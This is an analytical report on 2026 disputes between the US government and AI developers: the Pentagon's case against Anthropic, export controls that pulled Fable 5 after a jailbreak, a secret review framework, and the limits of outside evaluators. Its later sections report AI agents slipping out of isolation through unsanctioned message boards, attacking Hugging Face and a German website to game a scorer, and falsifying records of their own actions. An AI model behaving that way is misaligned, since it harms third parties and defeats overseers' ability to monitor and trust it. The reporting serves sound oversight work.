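OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon hours after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". In a leaked internal memo that the district court describes, Amodei called this layer "safety theater" and accused both of lying about the issues. Amodei was writing about a rival that had just taken his customer, so his description is weak evidence of what the layer does.

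If the layer can block a lawful request, it is in one respect a stronger limit than Anthropic's, which nobody could enforce technically. It would also fit the D.C. Circuit majority's definition of manipulating a product to deny its use, but the Pentagon agreed to it. A developer's limits therefore become a supply chain risk when the Secretary objects to them, so the outcome depends heavily on who the Secretary is and how well he gets on with the company.

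Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Retired military officers, 149 former judges and several trade associations also filed in its support. Thayer's was the only outside brief for the Pentagon. The support for Anthropic suggests that companies with no stake in Claude saw a danger to themselves, though it doesn't show that Anthropic was right.

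### A check on abuse or private rule?

Thayer objects mainly to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of essential AI "reserves control over lawful military uses". Buying from such a company means accepting its judgement as well as its product. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's constitutional version of this point, which is that the President and his Secretary of War should weigh the dangers on each side.

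The principle that a supplier may set conditions protects Anthropic's two limits, but it would also protect bad conditions set by other companies. One developer could refuse to let its model help defend Taiwan, and another could bar tax inspectors from using its model to investigate fraud. If the government depended on such a developer, the owners' opinions would shape public policy.

But "veto" is a poor description of what Anthropic had. It couldn't detect or prevent a breach of its limits, and Hegseth himself said he had many other vendors. Replacing Claude would have taken time, which is a reason to arrange a transition, but refusing to sell for a particular purpose did not give the company command of the armed forces.

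A refusal can also be useful even when it doesn't stop the government. If AI replaces analysts and soldiers who might have refused an order or talked about it, part of that ability to refuse or disclose passes to the few companies that supply the AI. Anthropic's refusal didn't keep the Pentagon from getting AI, but it showed Congress and the public, who rarely learn much about negotiations over classified systems, that officials didn't want a contractual ban on mass surveillance or autonomous killing.

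The September ruling may make such warnings rarer. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that it could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. The punishment matters more than the lost contract because, while a company with Anthropic's other customers and money could survive losing the defence market, a smaller supplier that depends on military contracts would probably sign and keep quiet.

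The two limits also have different justifications. The limit on autonomous weapons was mostly a claim about what Claude can do reliably, which a manufacturer usually knows better than a customer. The Pentagon can test that claim, and the limit should change as models improve. The limit on surveillance was a judgement about what a government should be allowed to do to its citizens, on which Anthropic has no special authority. Anthropic's justification for it is that the law has a gap and someone should refuse to exploit it until the gap is closed. The most defensible arrangement lets a company state both kinds of limit before it signs a contract, but gives it no power to approve or reject particular operations once the work has begun.

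### What a statute could settle

Congress could fill the gap by passing a statute. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause permits only lawful uses, so a new prohibition would narrow every supplier's contract at once, including those of companies that never objected, whereas Anthropic's refusal bound only Anthropic. A statute would also address the complaint about private rule, because elected legislators would have written the limit.

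Present law leaves the most room for surveillance. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past location records from a phone company. But agencies can buy similar data from commercial brokers. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it didn't think it needed a warrant to use phone location data it had bought, including data on Americans. A few analysts can follow only a few people this way, but a model could combine the purchased data with other records and follow millions. The House passed a bill in April 2024 to stop agencies from buying such data without a court order, but the Senate never voted on it.

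The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban such weapons, and the defence secretary can rewrite it without Congress. A statute could require a person to approve each strike, with exceptions for systems such as ship defences that must react to missiles within seconds. Legislators would find it harder to specify how reliable a model must be, because the right threshold will differ between a drone over open sea and one over a city. They could instead require independent tests before each new use and let the testers set the threshold.

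Congress could also amend the 2018 act so that a finding of supply chain risk requires deception, hostile intent or foreign control. The Pentagon could still decline to buy from a company whose terms it disliked, but it couldn't treat openly stated terms as sabotage. This reform would be smaller than regulating surveillance or weapons, and it would protect refusals on subjects Congress hasn't yet considered.

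Even good statutes would leave some need for suppliers who can refuse. People seldom know that an agency has secretly watched them, so they struggle to bring a case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and journalists could not challenge a surveillance law because they hadn't shown that the government was certain to intercept their calls. A supplier that can't see how its customer uses the model would also struggle to report a violation. A law against mass surveillance would therefore need inspectors with access to the classified systems, and a protected way for the people who run those systems to report violations.

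## Whether a government can stop a release without ruling by discretion

The Pentagon dispute was about what the government may do with a model it buys. In June 2026 federal officials also began deciding whether other people could use a model. Hardly anyone disputes that a government should be able to stop a company from selling a model that could cripple a power grid, and Anthropic itself wants officials to be able to block unsafe releases. The disagreement is over whether officials can have that power without also being free to block any company's release and give no reason.

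### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to create the classified benchmark for designating covered frontier models. The NSA's director sets the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might never learn why its model qualified.

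Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The framework gives the government 30 days with a covered model before trusted partners receive it. A company that wanted its partners to start on 1 October would hand the model over at the beginning of September.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that news reports were often wrong to describe this as a 30-day wait before public release. The order doesn't define a trusted partner, limit how long the partners have the model to themselves, or mention a date for releasing it to everyone else. A developer and the government could therefore agree to restrict a model to a small group indefinitely.

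The order authorises no mandatory licence and gives developers no enforceable rights. A less noticed but more important clause preserves agencies' existing powers, so the promise not to create a licence under the order didn't stop the Commerce Department from requiring one under export law.

The order looked mild at first. An earlier draft had given the government 90 days with each model, and the White House cancelled a signing ceremony planned for 21 May after technology executives objected. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* doubted the order would change much in practice, because the main developers already let CAISI test their models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that a voluntary system would have gaps if a major developer declined to take part. Ten days after the order was signed, officials used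 a compulsory power.

### The afternoon of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing. Amazon's researchers then found a way past Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it, according to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

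Officials spent hours that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, one of them told Axios. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at about 5:30 p.m., and by 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)).

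Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or making it available to any "foreign person" anywhere. The requirement applied "until further notice", according to the letter as quoted by News Times (2026). A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the restriction covered a user in Paris, a French student in Boston and Anthropic's own engineers on work visas, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, the Miami Herald reported. Because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, Americans lost both models too.

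### What each side said about the evidence

Trump's adviser David Sacks gave the government's side on social media the next day. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that Dario Amodei had refused when officials asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said the administration then acted "reluctantly" and that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". He also claimed that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable.

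Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, describes a much smaller problem. The company said it had received only verbal evidence. As it understood the jailbreak technique, a user asked Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and Fable found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, and that recalling models over a narrow one would halt nearly all releases across the industry.

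Later that month, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that Fable had once written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But the company also ran the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried could write the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

If those tests are right, Amazon's demonstration gave an attacker nothing new. But the tests are weaker evidence about the technique, because Haiku's ability to exploit an easy vulnerability doesn't show what Fable would have done with the same prompts and a harder target. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the comparison with weaker models isn't enough to establish that.

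The government has given the public much less to examine. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that assessment was CAISI's job (S&P Global (2026)). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion, and strong safeguards can still have a dangerous flaw, but the reported finding seems at odds with an order that removed the model worldwide.

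The evidence applies even less well to Mythos. A jailbreak matters because it gets around safeguards, and the Mythos partners were already allowed to use a version with fewer safeguards. Officials may have worried separately about foreign partners, but both public accounts of the dispute are about Fable.

### How the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick told Anthropic that "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees could use Mythos 5 without a licence, as could Anthropic's own foreign employees (Reddie (2026)). According to Bove (2026), the list of partners had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on it. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day.

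Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from Anthropic. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. It also blocks more of ordinary programmers' harmless coding requests than before.

Anthropic also committed to give government testers early access to important new models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a common standard for the industry. It describes these commitments as a mixture of existing work and its own proposals. Anthropic was poorly placed to offer less because the government had just switched off its best product, and Bove notes that the company was also preparing to sell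 shares to the public.

### GPT-5.6 and the White House denial

By then the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. This was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. GPT-5.6 fell below OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cyber risk in the company's own tests. The model found the beginnings of an exploit when targeting the Firefox and Chrome browsers but never produced one that worked.

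The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but hadn't expected officials to approve each customer. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company sent names to the government, which gave feedback. OpenAI said publicly that it was acting at the government's request and didn't think such a process should become "the long-term default".

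CAISI continued testing, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer its questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light", and the model went on general release two days later. A White House official disputed the source's account. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes the official's statement that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

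The denial is legally correct, since no statute required OpenAI to wait and the executive order disclaims any such requirement, but it is less convincing as a description of what happened. Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, though he didn't say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). OpenAI also knew that Anthropic had refused a similar request two weeks earlier and received a binding order the same day. Kessler later made the connection explicit, telling Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the executive order's path.

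When the controls on Fable ended, Lutnick himself had written that his department worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Fable was under a licence requirement at the time, so this doesn't contradict the statement about GPT-5.6. Still, a developer hearing both would probably assume that it needed approval.

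Altman thought the testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and he expected OpenAI's next release to go more smoothly.

### A rulebook that few have read

In mid-July CNBC reported that, under a new programme called Gold Eagle, government officials would decide which organisations got early access through Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The report relied on unnamed sources, and the White House insisted that participation was voluntary. If the sources were right, a choice that the June order described as joint had become the government's within about six weeks. DW reported that the administration hadn't revealed how it would vet organisations for access to Mythos.

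Officials finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline and decided not to publish it. Under the order, the benchmark is classified but the framework is not. A White House official acknowledged the difference, but said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, and on 4 August the White House went through the framework with them and several other large companies, including Meta and Nvidia. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders couldn't find out, including which models it covers.

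Some of the framework's contents have leaked. It reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present a national security risk. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a person familiar with the briefing who said the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Under the framework, developers should submit a model when it is almost ready to launch. Officials from several agencies then review it in a secure environment, and the developer's own staff have limited access during the review. This limit on staff access could be important because companies otherwise decide for themselves how to use a new model internally, but nobody outside the process can confirm that the rule exists.

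Smaller developers complain that the largest companies helped to write rules that the rest of the industry can't read. Google can design its next model with the framework in mind, while a start-up has to guess what it requires. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which spares their developers the 30-day review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". They don't know whether they could volunteer a model for review, or what would happen if they did. The omission also means the framework doesn't cover the Chinese open models that worry American officials most.

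The government has a good reason to keep its test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to do well on them. That reason doesn't apply to the definition of a covered model, the steps of the review or the way to object to a decision, and publishing those would tell an attacker very little.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

The June controls had two legal bases, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers call this notice an "is informed"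 letter, and it takes effect at once, without public comment. Kessler told Congress that it also doesn't need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considered the legal framework "facially plausible" (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*), but the framework depends on treating the use of a model as an export. When someone in Toronto asks Fable a question, the answer crosses the border while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely isn't an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests members didn't think the law already covered it.

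Commerce could reply that access gives away some of the technology, because foreign developers can use it for distillation, which copies a model through its answers. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States don't cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make model access one either.

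Rozenshtein discusses another theory, that some of the answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. This could justify restricting those answers. It would justify a ban on helping a Canadian with a spreadsheet only if Anthropic's safeguards couldn't separate such requests from those seeking the controlled information, and whether they could was a disputed factual question.

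The order's reach is also hard to explain. The regulation concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreigner. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported capabilities gave a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

No court has settled any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The Commerce Department can therefore use the same theory again. The 2018 act also exempts export decisions from the usual statute on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger mostly has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution,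 not just that they misjudged the evidence.

### An emergency or a licence

The June order is easiest to defend in light of the circumstances on the day it was issued. Three days after the launch, a credible company told officials that it had got past the safeguards on a model with exceptional hacking abilities. Anthropic says the model was available to hundreds of millions of people. A mistaken shutdown costs money and annoys customers, but unlike a successful attack on a hospital, it can be reversed. Officials tried persuasion first, and when it failed, no statute authorized a milder order. Even the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, one of the sharpest attacks on the policy, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

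That defence gets weaker over time. Within a week, officials could have run the same comparison with other models that Anthropic ran, then narrowed the order or explained why they wouldn't. Instead, the order stayed in force unchanged for two weeks and kept Mythos from many of the organisations using it to repair their systems.

Critics say the government has created de facto licensing, in which a developer needs official consent though no law requires it. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called it an "informal" licensing system without consistent rules, and Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime". Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, uses much the same language as the left-leaning Center for American Progress. Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic, warned about two weeks later that holding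 back the best American models departed from Trump's own strategy "at our peril" (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)).

Licensing of this kind could allow favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. Or a president could delay one company's model while clearing a competitor in which the president's family had invested. There is no public evidence that either has happened, but if one did, the public might never know, because nobody outside the process can see the criteria.

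The limited evidence on favouritism is mixed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was fighting Anthropic in court, celebrated the export controls. Yet a week after they began, Trump said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and that he didn't see it as a security threat (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026)). OpenAI, which had agreed to the Pentagon's terms, then had its own launch restricted. OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received an order, but Anthropic had first refused a request.

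Rasser thinks the episode shows a different kind of capture, in which a private company's unvalidated claims determined what the government did. Amazon invests in Anthropic, supplies its computing power and competes with it, so officials had particular reason to check Amazon's report independently. They may have checked it, but they haven't shown that they did.

Each reading seems right about a different month. In June officials were improvising after a warning they couldn't safely ignore, and an emergency like that can excuse a hasty order. By August they had spent two months writing rules, and the emergency doesn't excuse their choice to show the finished rules only to selected companies, which left most of the industry unable to read them.

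### What would have helped in June

The most obvious fault was that a narrow jailbreak led to a worldwide shutdown. Rasser wants Congress to create proportionate remedies between doing nothing and switching a model off. For example, officials might first order a developer to block a particular technique within three days, then order it to refuse all cybersecurity requests, and suspend the whole model only if those steps failed. Anthropic's eventual fix was to block the technique, and everyone who used Fable for other work could have kept using it in the meantime. A binding order would also have dealt with the refusal that Sacks described, because Amodei would have had to fix the problem even if he didn't think it was serious.

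With published criteria, Anthropic would have known what it had to fix, and its competitors would have known whether they might face controls next. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether other models had the same capability, whether the department had judged all of them by the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Mayer Brown suggests that the department could publish technical parameters in a temporary category of its export control list, which would apply to every developer.

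Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would measure how much a technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill an attacker needs to use it, and how easily people could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could already do the same things. With such a scale, the two sides could have argued about something specific on 12 June. But developers benefit from a lenient scale, so the government would need to set the level at which it acts.

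A time limit would have prevented the order from applying "until further notice". The Center for American Progress wants any power to restrict a model to be temporary. A 14-day limit would have ended the order on 26 June, only four days early, while a 7-day limit would have ended it 11 days early. More importantly, officials would have had to justify keeping the model offline, instead of waiting for Anthropic to persuade them to lift the order. They could get around the limit by renewing the order every week, so a renewal should require better evidence than the original order did, and preferably a judge's agreement.

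A court could have tested both the evidence and the claim that using a model is an export, but ordinary litigation is too slow. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic waited 17 days for a temporary order, almost as long as Fable was offline. The final ruling, reported in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), took more than five months. A useful right of appeal would need a deadline of a few days and a judge cleared to read classified evidence. The Center for American Progress also wants these protections to apply whichever legal authority the government uses. Otherwise, officials could avoid a new statute by sending another export letter.

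Congressional override would have done the least in June. Congress rarely passes anything in 18 days, and since *INS v. Chadha* (1983) it can cancel an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Congress would have more influence if the emergency power expired every year or two unless members voted to renew it. They could then refuse to renew it until the administration published the framework.

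Even with all of these measures, officials would still have had two incompatible descriptions of the same jailbreak. Rasser's main proposal is a permanent review agency, created by statute and protected from industry and political pressure, that would examine such claims the same way for every developer. In June it could have tried Amazon's technique on Fable and several competing models over a weekend. Unlike Amazon or Anthropic, it would have had no commercial stake in the result.

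## Whether outside evaluators can know enough to judge

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, seems to have examined Fable days before the government forced the model offline in June. But according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI's evaluations had little influence, and the decision came from a struggle among officials and business leaders who could sway the president. An evaluator may not learn enough to judge a model, and even if it does, others may not have to act on its findings.

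### What each kind of access can show

Anyone with an account can test a public model. If testers get it to help with a cyberattack, they have shown that its safeguards can fail. If they don't, they learn much less, because a refusal looks the same whether the model lacks the skill or its safeguards block it from using that skill.

If a developer gives testers a version with fewer safeguards, they can see what the model can do at its most dangerous, and comparing it with the public version shows how much protection the safeguards add. Neither version necessarily shows how the model behaves in ordinary use, since models can sometimes tell they are being tested and may act differently. Access to a model's internal workings can help with this problem. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only ask a model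 questions and read its answers will miss too much.

Outside evaluators can learn things from a company's records that they can't learn by testing its model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, used non-public material to check part of Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says the report doesn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey about use of its model, and METR thought the sample size and the questions made the results weak evidence about the overall risk. Testing the model alone could not have revealed that flaw. But evaluators who review documents still depend on the company to hand over the right ones.

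An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can request more documents as needed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is the only way to assess some of the worst risks. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, points out that outsiders have usually tested a nearly finished model shortly before release. By then, an earlier version could have copied itself somewhere inside the company or tampered with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every internal use of a model. Apollo is becoming an embedded evaluator, so it benefits if developers accept this argument, but the incidents of 2026 support the argument.

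### Who evaluates, and on whose terms

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow classified testing, which few private evaluators could do. NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so CAISI can recommend changes but can't require them.

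CAISI is also small and unsettled. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The government hired and fired a director within days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there will soften the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring more money. It is easier to verify that the centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

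Britain's AI Security Institute has more money but less control over what it sees. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let the US government review new models before the institute tested them, "because they're American companies" (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Ross Kelly 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The administration then dropped its request, the Telegraph reported on 11 October (The Straits Times 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*). The institute therefore needed consent from both the developer and a foreign government, and neither was legally required to give it.

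Anthropic has gone furthest in giving private evaluators access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says the company has begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biological-risk specialist, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess.

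METR's first report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows both the value and the limits of having evaluators work inside a company. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a reasonable concern. METR had kept the right to say that redactions occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still have to trust METR on the most important parts. Researchers at both organisations were also very unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, so even an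 evaluator who sees nearly everything may not reach a firm answer.

OpenAI then signed agreements on 16 November with four assessors, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman pledged on 12 September.

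| Evaluator | Who pays | Who may publish | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | US government | The government; CAISI has stopped publishing its research | No; the Commerce Department used export controls in June |
| UK AI Security Institute | British government | The institute, which has published findings on an Anthropic model | No |
| METR inside Anthropic | METR, whose standard policy is to refuse payment for such assessments | METR, after Anthropic's redactions | No |
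| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | The evaluators; OpenAI supplied free use of a model | The evaluators, after OpenAI's redactions | No |

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. METR's criticism of the February risk report suggests that these ties haven't stopped it from speaking out. Gyges also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. These objections are harder to answer. Bank supervisors, by contrast, have authority that the bank can't revoke.

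### Six days at OpenAI

The best test so far of what outsiders can learn came after AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during an evaluation of their hacking ability in July 2026. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an investigation by two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another organisation that works on AI safety. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

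About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate through an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Many agents with impossible tasks therefore looked for a way to fool the automated scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how it worked. They recognised that this was unethical and outside their instructions, but they joined in because they thought it would help the other agents.

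OpenAI gave the investigators a lot of access. They read, or had software read, about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, along with 1.2 million entries from the message board. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing services for free. OpenAI had planned only a two-day visit, but it invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data, and they revised their report substantially each time. On the first visit they had about 285 transcripts, less than a quarter of those they eventually saw.

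Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although Sol accounted for the other 5% of the agents. They caught Sol making errors and judging the agents too charitably, and they couldn't rule out that it had deceived them. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the record of their own actions. The cases the investigators found were small and obvious experiments, but they might have missed subtler ones.

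The more serious limit was the scope. OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the parties agreed on seven questions. They excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards and its plans to fix the problem. According to The Decoder, METR had previously said that an independent investigation should trace the causes of such behaviour in training and assess whether the planned fixes would work, which could take weeks or months. An official deciding whether OpenAI could safely resume the work would need those answers more than a precise count of the attackers.

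### What the companies disclosed and what others found

OpenAI disclosed the attack in July. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes further details that emerged in August. At a security conference, OpenAI said agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of its own infrastructure had continued after 13 July. So the company revealed some facts that the investigators had agreed not to examine. The investigators added an independent account of why the agents acted as they did and how they tried to falsify records.

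Neither account disclosed a May incident in which OpenAI agents hacked a German website and used it as another message board. Reuters revealed it on 4 September, nine days after the investigators published. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, recounts that Reuters reported OpenAI officials had known for weeks "but kept it under wraps". The period the investigators examined began in late June, so even a perfect investigation of that period would have missed the incident.

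OpenAI's disclosure also prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. The company reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found three in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations, according to Logan Kelly's *Anthropic Audited 141,006 Eval Runs, Then Wrote Rules for Everyone*, a post on a software vendor's blog. An outsider who picked 1,000 of those runs at random would have had only about a 2% chance of seeing any of the three. Access to records is therefore of little use without the staff and tools to search them all. Anthropic had both, but didn't look until after OpenAI's disclosure.

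By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company says it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. It judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. A company trying to protect its reputation could have blamed the setup alone, so Anthropic's criticism of its models is fairly credible. Its finding of no concealment deserves more caution because it was judging its own models. That finding also doesn't cover a separate case reported by British government testers, apparently the one Irwin mentions, in which the AI Security Institute found an Anthropic model using "multiple fake identities".

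No single source would have been enough. The companies had the records, the evaluators could interpret some of them without a commercial interest in the answer, and a journalist found an incident that one company hadn't announced. A system that relies only on invited evaluators would lose what journalists find, so it also needs legal protection for employees who report what they know.

### Models that never leave the company

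The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell, so no test tied to a public release would have applied to it. Apollo had warned about this gap in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which argued that companies would use their strongest systems internally first, especially to speed up AI research, with little outside scrutiny. A company could then gain a large and undetected advantage over everyone else, including its government.

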